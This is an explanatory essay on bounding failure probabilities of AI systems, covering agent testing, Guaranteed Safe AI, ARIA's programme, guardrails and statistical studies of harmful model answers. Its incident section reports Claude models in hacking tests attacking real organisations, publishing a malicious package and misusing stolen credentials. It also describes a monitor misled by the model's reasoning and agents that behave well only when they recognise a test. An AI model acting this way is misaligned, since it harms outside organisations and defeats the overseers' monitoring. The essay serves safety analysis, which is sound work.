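A language-model agent uses tools, such as a web browser and a command line, to work on a task through many steps without further instructions. It is the hardest of the three to certify, partly because no instrument measures harm. Suppose a grader gives none of 100,000 test runs a score of 7 or more. The failure-free bound then limits the rate of such scores to 3 in 100,000 runs. If the grader recognises only half of all harmful runs, the limit on harmful runs is 6 in 100,000. But measuring the grader's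 miss rate requires harmful runs that someone other than the grader has identified, and these must resemble the ones this agent would produce.

The distribution of the inputs is also unknown, because some users look for inputs that cause failure. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, so a test can cover almost none of them. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) adds that users can embed a model in larger programs that call it repeatedly, which multiplies the possibilities. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

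A small failure probability per attempt gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds is 95 percent. The engineer could instead drop P and bound the failure probability for the worst permitted input, but then a single permitted prompt that always causes a failure would raise the bound to 1.

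The agent's actions change the situations it faces later. A password it finds in the first hour may open a database in the tenth, and no set of separate prompts would include that situation. Developers therefore have to test whole tasks. If a task takes 20 hours, the 2,995 failure-free runs needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 take about 60,000 hours of computing. Developers can run them in parallel, but each run needs a realistic environment that responds to the agent's actions.

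Finally, the agent may be able to tell tests from real use. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, passing any number of tests puts no bound on its failure probability in use. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this kind of deception difficult to rule out by testing. They also expect gradual changes in the inputs to undermine long-term guarantees.

### Claude models that entered real systems

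In 2026 a false assumption about the test environment affected real organisations. The AI company Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment of the first three.

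In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later realised its mistake and stopped, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

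The testers' admissible set included only scenarios in which the model's actions could not affect outsiders. The upper bound on harm to outsiders was therefore zero for any model, however recklessly it acted. Because the real environment lay outside the set, the bound did not apply there.

Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything was simulated, but later withdrew that confident claim. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that it had no authorisation. The two models therefore respond to different facts about their surroundings, so a test that varies only one of those facts could miss the danger.

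The incidents also show how much a failure probability depends on P. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is 1.5 failures per 100 million transcripts. But few of those transcripts combined an open connection with an exercise that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic simulated this combination, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

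Even the 30 percent figure is hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in the recreated exercise. Their failure probability on the real internet could be much lower, or it could be similar if they would mistakenly state the same thing there.

One of the graders also failed. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run to look for reckless behaviour. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the stakes as not real. A miss rate averaged over many kinds of harmful run would conceal this failure, because the same faulty argument causes the attack and hides it from the monitor. Monitors that block actions during the run caught the behaviour reliably.

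Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation cannot help when the task needs the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

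Dalrymple and colleagues define a family of approaches called *Guaranteed Safe AI*, the fullest attempt to make the certification problem well posed for AI. These approaches have three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. Both results assume that the world model is right.

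The formal version resembles optimal uncertainty quantification. A policy π chooses each action on the basis of past observations. The world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions for what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. If that number is the highest failure probability under any distribution in the set, the certificate is

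ψ(π, m) ≤ ε.

The world model then takes the place of the admissible set, and the specification includes the response and the threshold. The main added requirement is that the model must cover every future effect of the system's actions that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to choose the acceptable risk through collective deliberation.

They rank each component by the assurance it could provide. The ranking for world models runs from having no model, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. The ranking for verifiers runs from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to check. A verifier that always gives a true upper bound is at level 9 of 10. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the input space remains unexamined.

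Human behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to inspect. The world model can instead list possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to check each one. Like other worst-case bounds, the result is pessimistic. If the list includes a pedestrian who jumps in front of the car at the last moment, no car will pass verification, and if it doesn't, someone has to justify leaving that pedestrian out.

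Specifications are hardest to write for general-purpose systems. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a model of what people do with advice. A weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn against using a convenient substitute for harm, because a measure that follows harm closely in ordinary cases can diverge from it once a capable system optimises for a good score.

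They recommend checking the world model during use and switching to a trusted backup when observations contradict it. In the capture-the-flag exercises, if the model had described a network with no outside connection, the first reply from a real website would have contradicted it. A simple program could have stopped the run at that point without judging the agent's intentions.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

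Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within proven limits. The programme would develop modelling tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result in a field such as electricity grids or clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

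ARIA dropped the second of these parts in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so it was no longer worth funding a dedicated team to develop abilities that would soon exist anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the team to the modelling and proof tools. It later cancelled a planned second round of physical applications and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity.

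Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains as technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. The plan still treats a specification as an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. She lists as an open question how far the programme can rely on AI agents to be steerable while they help write the models and proofs.

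In late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in 2027. Its web page announces eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and have targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its funding page invites more teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate team will then attack the software. Earlier projects on physical systems, such as one on medicine supply chains, will run to their scheduled end.

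The new focus makes the certification problem much easier to state. A security property of a program, such as never revealing a key, either holds or doesn't, and a proof can cover every input. The engineer therefore needs no distribution P, and the proof holds whichever inputs attackers choose. It does depend on a *threat model*, a list of what attackers can do. The programme has largely set aside, at least for now, its original and harder aim of bounding the harm that an autonomous system does in the physical world.

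### The system-safety objection

Some safety engineers doubt that a probability is the right target. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the lessons Nancy Leveson drew from studying accidents in software-controlled systems. Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that other descriptions of risk may be more useful than probabilities. Accidents often arise from interactions between machines, people and institutions. Engineers can't analyse these interactions part by part because they are too entangled, and they are also too organised for statistics.

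Dobbe discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road. The system was not designed to recognise such a truck, and US investigators found that the design also allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. A lower error rate would have been one remedy. Leveson's approach is instead to find constraints, such as allowing Autopilot only where a vision system error cannot cause an accident, and to assign someone to enforce each one.

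The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a stronger case against stating safety as a single response. The authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, many of whom fell into debt and lost their homes. If G had been the classification error, a low failure probability would not have measured what happened to a family after a false accusation. Dobbe argues that a model of the whole process, including the effect of mistakes on families, would have shown the need for a proper way to contest the decision.

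Much of this objection concerns the choice of G rather than the use of probability. Engineers can define the response for a whole system so that it measures how close the system is to a dangerous state. Guaranteed Safe AI already includes some of what Dobbe asks for, such as a model of the surroundings, monitoring during use and a fallback. Constraints can also fail, so it matters how often they do. But a tolerance ε does not identify the missing constraint or the person responsible for it, and nobody has a credible probability distribution for how an institution will treat the people it accuses, so Dobbe's method is more useful for such hazards than a probability bound.

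### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Another objection is that, even if the aim is right, the world model cannot exist. A proof is about symbols, and in most of the cases people worry about, the symbols describe the world only roughly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system verifying that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a bound. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does.

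Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is 99 percent for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 steps, but 37 percent for ε = 10⁻³ and 1,000 steps. The formula is correct, but the value of ε needs supporting evidence, and for a new kind of situation there may be none.

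They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker, because a plan needs only one route that works and the planner can correct course along the way, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every route. Their remaining reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

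Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, answers that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that allow proofs. Engineering disciplines already have precise models, each based on a more detailed one, as models of digital circuits are based on the physics of semiconductors. His main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. An untrusted AI system could propose a design with a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. He concedes that the period before such designs replace existing systems will be dangerous.

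Omohundro's example of "Rowhammer" attacks shows how much a proof of safety must cover. In these attacks, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits change, which can expose secret keys. Even if a proof about the digital layer is valid, the attack can succeed in the physical layer below. He concludes that the proof has to extend to the electronics, and that a capable AI adversary will look for any layer the proof leaves out.

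His reply works best when the property belongs to the system the engineers are designing. They can try to prove that a firewall blocks every unauthorised connection, because they control the firewall. Proving that an agent with internet access harms nobody is a much larger task than proving that a sandbox has no outside connection, because the proof would have to cover every computer the agent can reach. Publishing a package on PyPI is an ordinary action, but the damage from Mythos 5's package depended on fifteen systems that no tester had modelled.

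## What failure bounds have been obtained for AI systems?

Most failure bounds that researchers have computed since 2025 cover far smaller events than harm to the outside world. Typical examples are a robot leaving a corridor within two seconds, a car getting too close to another in the next time step, or a language model giving a harmful answer to one prompt. Some of these bounds are guarantees under stated assumptions. Others are estimates or extrapolations that may be too low.

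### What a simulated failure rate leaves out

Developers test robots and driverless cars largely in simulation, so they need a way to get from a simulated failure rate to a real one. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. Formal methods would first prove that no failure can occur in some of the situations the machine may meet. For the rest, the failure probability is at most

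measured failure rate + statistical error + system error + environment error.

The statistical error is the difference between the failure rate measured in a limited number of simulated runs and the rate that infinitely many runs would give. The system error is the change in failure probability when the real machine replaces the simulated one, and the environment error is the change when real surroundings replace simulated ones.

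Suppose a simulated car completes 30 million trips without a crash. At 95 percent confidence, the statistical error is at most 10⁻⁷ per trip. But suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs on one real trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in half of those cases. The environment error is then 5 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, which is 500 times the bound on the statistical error, and running more simulated trips does not reduce it.

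The inequality is true but hard to use, because the environment error is the difference between two failure probabilities, and the real one is unknown. He and colleagues suggest estimating how much more often each situation occurs in reality than in the simulator, and concentrating on the dangerous ones. They also suggest extreme value theory for the statistical part, but concede that its assumptions may not hold in most practical cases. The paper outlines an approach and does not certify any particular machine.

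### A robot in a corridor

In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) obtained a numerical failure bound for a four-legged robot walking down a corridor one metre wide. The robot's controller is conventional, but a learned one could replace it because the method only corrects the commands that a controller proposes.

A *barrier function* h measures how safe a state is. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the corridor, h = 0.5² − y², where y is the robot's distance from the centre line in metres. At each step, a filter picks the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies

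P[h(next state) ≥ α h(current state)] ≥ 1 − δ.

The constant α, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. A robot that starts in this region then stays there for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H.

In the simulation, δ was 0.1 and the robot took 20 steps of a tenth of a second each. Since 0.9²⁰ is 0.12, the proven upper bound on the probability of leaving the corridor is 88 percent. Far fewer than 88 percent of the simulated runs left it. The bound is loose partly because it assumes that every step has the maximum allowed failure probability of 10 percent.

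To check the condition, the filter needs some information about the disturbances that push the robot sideways. One version uses only a mean and Markov's inequality, the seesaw bound from earlier. Another adds the variance and uses Cantelli's inequality, which also gave the 6.2 percent for the floor beam. With the mean alone, no command satisfied the condition once the disturbance's standard deviation reached 3 centimetres. The version with the variance worked until about 16 centimetres. For rare failures, the variance version still needs the same impractical margins as any other bound based only on a mean and a variance.

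Two other versions use recorded disturbances instead. One applies Hoeffding's inequality to 3,252 of them, and the other applies the scenario approach to 113. Each step's bound then holds with 99 percent confidence, from which Mestres and colleagues derive 80 percent confidence for all 20 steps together. This derivation seems to need a further argument, because the 99 percent applies to any state chosen in advance, but the states the robot reaches depend on the same recorded data through the filter's earlier commands.

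If we ignore that problem, a bound of 1 in 1,000 over the same two seconds would require a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Establishing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 200,000 recorded disturbances, according to the scenario formula.

The team also sent a real robot over a sloping ramp covered with slippery plates. The plain controller, and a filter that ignored disturbances, consistently let the robot slide out of the safe region. The Hoeffding version, which used data from 5,000 earlier steps, succeeded in four of five runs. This is a clear improvement, but from one failure in five runs we can conclude only that the failure probability is below 66 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

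### Certificates for a single step

The corridor calculation assumes a formula for how the robot moves. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assumes neither a formula nor a distribution for the disturbances. Its method uses only observations of where the system goes in one step from many sampled states. In a typical certificate, the confidence is at least 1 − 10⁻⁶ that, from at least 95 percent of the safe states, the system will still be safe one step later with probability at least 95 percent.

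- The innermost 95 percent concerns chance. From a given state, random disturbances take the system out of the safe region at most 5 percent of the time.
- The other 95 percent is a share of the safe region by volume. In the remaining 5 percent of states, the risk may be anything.
- The 1 − 10⁻⁶ is the confidence level.

The simplest method looks for a barrier function that fits every sampled step. It certified five of nine test systems, using from 15,053 samples for systems with two variables to 63,053 for those with six. The samples support the claim that a random step from a random safe state fails with probability at most 0.0025. This is stronger than the nested statement it implies, that at most 5 percent of states have a failure probability above 5 percent.

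The barrier function contributes nothing to this result. A function that is zero throughout the safe region fits whenever no sampled step leaves the region, and no allowed function fits if one does. The method therefore certifies a system exactly when the sample contains no failures. With the same 15,053 samples and the same confidence, the ordinary failure-free bound would be 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is tighter than 0.0025.

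Counting also doesn't require more samples as the number of state variables grows. The barrier function used by Wu and colleagues has 2ⁿ coefficients for n variables, and the sample size must grow with the number of coefficients. At 20 variables, the formula calls for about 840 million samples, although Wu and colleagues describe their sample size as independent of the number of state variables.

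Only one of their tests involved a learned controller. In a driving simulator, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) followed another car whose speed varied at random between 45 and 75 kilometres per hour. A step counted as safe if the gap between the cars was 5 to 15 metres and their speeds differed by at most 20 kilometres per hour. The methods that require every sampled step to be safe could not certify this policy, so at least one sampled step must have broken these limits.

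A more flexible method gives each state its own bound. For the learned policy, the bounds on the probability of leaving the limits in the next step averaged 16 percent, and they hold for at least 95 percent of states. A conventional speed controller did much better in the same simulator, with a bound of about 2 percent on the probability of leaving a range of 20 to 60 kilometres per hour.

A one-step guarantee is hard to extend to a whole journey. One proposal is to apply it again at every step, on the grounds that safety depends on where the system is and not on how often it goes there. But a car may spend much of its time in the 5 percent of states that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as those near the edge of the safe region. Even without that problem, if each step independently has a 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance that 20 steps are all safe is only 36 percent.

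It is easy to reuse data incorrectly in this field. Wu and colleagues correct a 2020 theorem that wrongly used the same samples at two levels of a nested guarantee. Two of them were on the team that produced the original theorem.

### How much data a lower threshold costs

Using the same safety data to improve a system and to test it normally invalidates the test, because the system has adapted to the data. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do both without invalidating the test. One model proposes an action, and another classifies the situation, for example as harmful or harmless. The framework uses labelled examples, called internal test data, to estimate how often each classification coincides with a violation of the user's constraint. An optimiser then picks the best action whose estimated probability of a violation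 is below the user's threshold.

The method deliberately overestimates that probability to compensate for reusing the data. Kim and colleagues prove that the system respects the threshold if the model is Lipschitz, with a known limit on its rate of change, and certain other conditions hold. They also prove that the amount of internal test data required is inversely proportional to the threshold. They tested the framework on production planning, simulated robots and a filter for chatbot answers.

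They call this the first scaling law proved in AI safety research. The rate is the same as for the failure-free bound of 3/n, but the advance is that it holds even when the data also shape the system. The rate is still slow for rare failures, since lowering the threshold from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ takes a million times as many labelled examples.

### Harmful answers to a single prompt

A language model generates text partly at random, and a tester can give it the same prompt thousands of times under exactly the conditions of use. The responses are then independent samples from the distribution that users would encounter, an advantage that engineers testing machines seldom have.

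In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. A second model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer when the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and when it answered each 10,000 times with its usual randomness.

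| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These counts directly give guaranteed bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. For 257 of the requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts per request. If the judge classified those answers correctly, the probability of a harmful answer to any one of these requests, chosen in advance, is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 95 percent confidence. For all 257 bounds to hold together at that confidence, each must be raised to 8.5 × 10⁻⁴.

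The bound for new requests is weaker. Olmo-3-7B answered one of 313 requests harmfully at the first attempt, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the share of new requests for which it would do so. If the testers had decided beforehand to use the second-highest harm score as a limit, conformal prediction would give a bound of 0.6 percent, which holds on average over repeated tests. Both figures assume that the 313 requests are a random sample of what users will ask, which is not true of a benchmark that researchers put together.

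A bound for one prompt also does not apply to other wordings of that prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimates below the reach of sampling

Sampling ten thousand answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation and provides little information about probabilities below 10⁻⁴. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simplified form of the problem, estimating how often prompts from an artificial source would make one particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that the model gives any answer the judge rates as harmful.

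Researchers have used importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, subtract the safe average from the unsafe average, and add the result to the copy's activity while it writes. The copy gives harmful answers much more often than the original, and importance sampling weights correct for this when estimating the original model's rate of harmful answers.

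With this method, 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling would find no harmful answer in 95 percent of tests of that size. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples and took a tenth to a twentieth of the computation.

These are estimates, not upper bounds, and they can miss kinds of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives. Mixing the two models at every token can reduce this danger. But with an even mix, a single answer of 100 tokens could still have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰, so mixing doesn't give a useful guarantee. Drawing 10,000 plain samples can't confirm an estimate far below 10⁻⁴ either.

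### Forecasts for queries nobody has tested

A widely used model answers far more queries than any test contains, and the most dangerous query in a million may be much worse than any in a test of a thousand.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how dangerous it will be. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that the logarithm of the highest such probability shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose, for example, that the logarithm halves each time:

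| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ |

The method fits a trend to the ten highest failure probabilities in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries, which is a form of the extreme value extrapolation described earlier. A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure, but the extended trend predicts that 100,000 queries will include one that causes a failure one time in ten.

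Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and the untuned versions of both. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this takes less computing than generating full answers. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value.

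Other forecasts were less accurate. Over all test sizes, the predictions for the single worst query were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

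A forecast that is too low a third of the time cannot replace an upper bound at 95 percent confidence. It can still be useful as a warning, because a developer can fix a problem before any user runs into it. The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues also point out that a trend based on ten values depends heavily on which queries were in the test.

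Angell and colleagues have since made similar forecasts from their own probability estimates. Their method removes the need to specify a harmful sentence in advance, but its forecasts are extrapolated from estimates.

### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible theory

All these results describe a system before its release, whereas a guardrail judges each action just before the system takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the probability of harm, which a guardrail could use.

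The paper's guardrail keeps a list of theories about how the world works, each with a probability that it updates as data arrive. It uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible. Averaging the theories' predictions would be risky, because the true theory may be in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic prediction on the whole list would be safe, but some theory will predict harm from almost any action.

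To decide which those are, the guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps every theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

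The average prediction is 0.77 percent. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B, and its bound is 2 percent. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 50 percent.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory (its probability before any data), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the short list forever, so the bound is never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, only misleading data can lower the probability of the true theory, and the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The data need not be independent, so the agent's own actions may influence them.

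The guarantee requires the true theory to have a non-zero prior probability, because no data can raise a prior of zero. This condition corresponds to the requirement in optimal uncertainty quantification that the admissible set must contain the real system. A non-zero prior is not enough in practice, however, because a smaller prior requires a smaller α. With 1,024 equally probable theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁵. If it takes 100 yes-or-no choices to specify a theory, and all combinations are equally probable, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². When α is this small, a single pessimistic theory can block an action until the data have almost completely ruled the theory out.

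The paper also gives a simpler bound for independent data. It uses the theory with the largest product of current probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. With only 1,024 possible theories about the payouts, they could calculate every probability exactly. They ran 10,000 games for each setting, and an agent could pull a lever up to 25 times per game.

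With a small α, the guardrail refused nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely refused anything and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction. The theorem gives no guarantee in this game once α reaches 1/1,024, so it doesn't cover the settings that let the agent play freely.

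The game also shows how risk accumulates when a limit applies to each action separately. One guardrail was given the true theory and blocked any action with more than a 10 percent risk. If every action carried exactly that risk, 93 percent of full-length games would still end in an explosion.

The data may also fail to distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "harm was recorded", because the two make the same predictions as long as the recording works. A guardrail that used only the most probable theory might therefore allow an agent to disable the recorder. If α is small enough, the short list will probably contain both theories. The guardrail can then refuse to let the agent disable the recorder if doing so is harmful under the first theory.

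For a real AI system, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, because there are far too many theories to list. The bound does not account for the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for these errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

### Comparison with engineering tolerances

The lowest failure bound for an AI system comes from counting road accidents. Waymo's record gave an upper bound of 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, roughly 400 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic failure condition.

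| System | Event | Evidence | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars | Death | 271.3 million miles | At most 1.7 per 100 million miles | Guarantee at 95% confidence, if the miles are comparable |
| Olmo-3-7B, one prompt | Harmful answer | 10,000 answers, none harmful | At most 3 × 10⁻⁴ per answer | Guarantee at 95% confidence, if the judge is right |
| Small open models, one prompt | Harmful answer | 500 answers from an altered model | About 10⁻⁴ per answer | Estimate |
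| Claude models from 2024 | Harmful answer to the worst of 90,000 queries | 900 queries | Within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse forecasts | Extrapolation |
| Learned car-following policy, simulated | Unsafe gap or speed after one step | Sampled steps | At most 16% on average | Guarantee for 95% of states |
| Four-legged robot, simulated | Leaves the corridor within two seconds | Mean and variance of the disturbances | At most 88% | Guarantee, if the model of the robot is right |

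Tolerances outside aviation are less strict. He et al. quote 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, which is close to the figures for a single prompt. For driverless cars they quote a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the people in a survey found acceptable. This rate doesn't specify a period of time, so it can't be compared with an hourly rate.

If a controller acts ten times a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows each step a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Showing that the controller meets this limit takes about 10¹⁴ steps without a failure, which a simulator running a million steps a second could complete in less than four years. The statistical error would then no longer be the main problem, because the system and environment errors would also have to be below 10⁻⁹.

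People send language models billions of queries a day, so collecting the three billion harmless answers needed for a bound of 10⁻⁹ per answer might take only days. Judging the answers is harder. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million would flag about 3,000 of the three billion even if all were harmless, and people would have to check each one.

None of the results in the table comes from a full optimal uncertainty quantification, which searches over response functions and distributions. The robot study comes closest because it uses Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities, which are optimal bounds under their assumptions. Jin and Sun ran the full method on a neural network in their work on magnesium plates, but the network replaced a simulation of the plate and was not the system under test.

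For steel balls and plates, the method used information that is of little use for a language model. Suppose a prompt has 100 words and the harm score runs from 0 to 10, with failure at 7. If changing one word can move the score from 0 to 10, every word has an oscillation of 10 and the diameter is 100. With a mean score of 1, McDiarmid's inequality gives an upper bound of 99.3 percent on the probability of failure, even if we pretend that the words are independent. Markov's inequality uses only the mean and gives 1/7, or 14 percent. To meet a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ with Markov's inequality, the mean score would have to be below 7 × 10⁻⁹, and confirming this by sampling would again take billions of answers.
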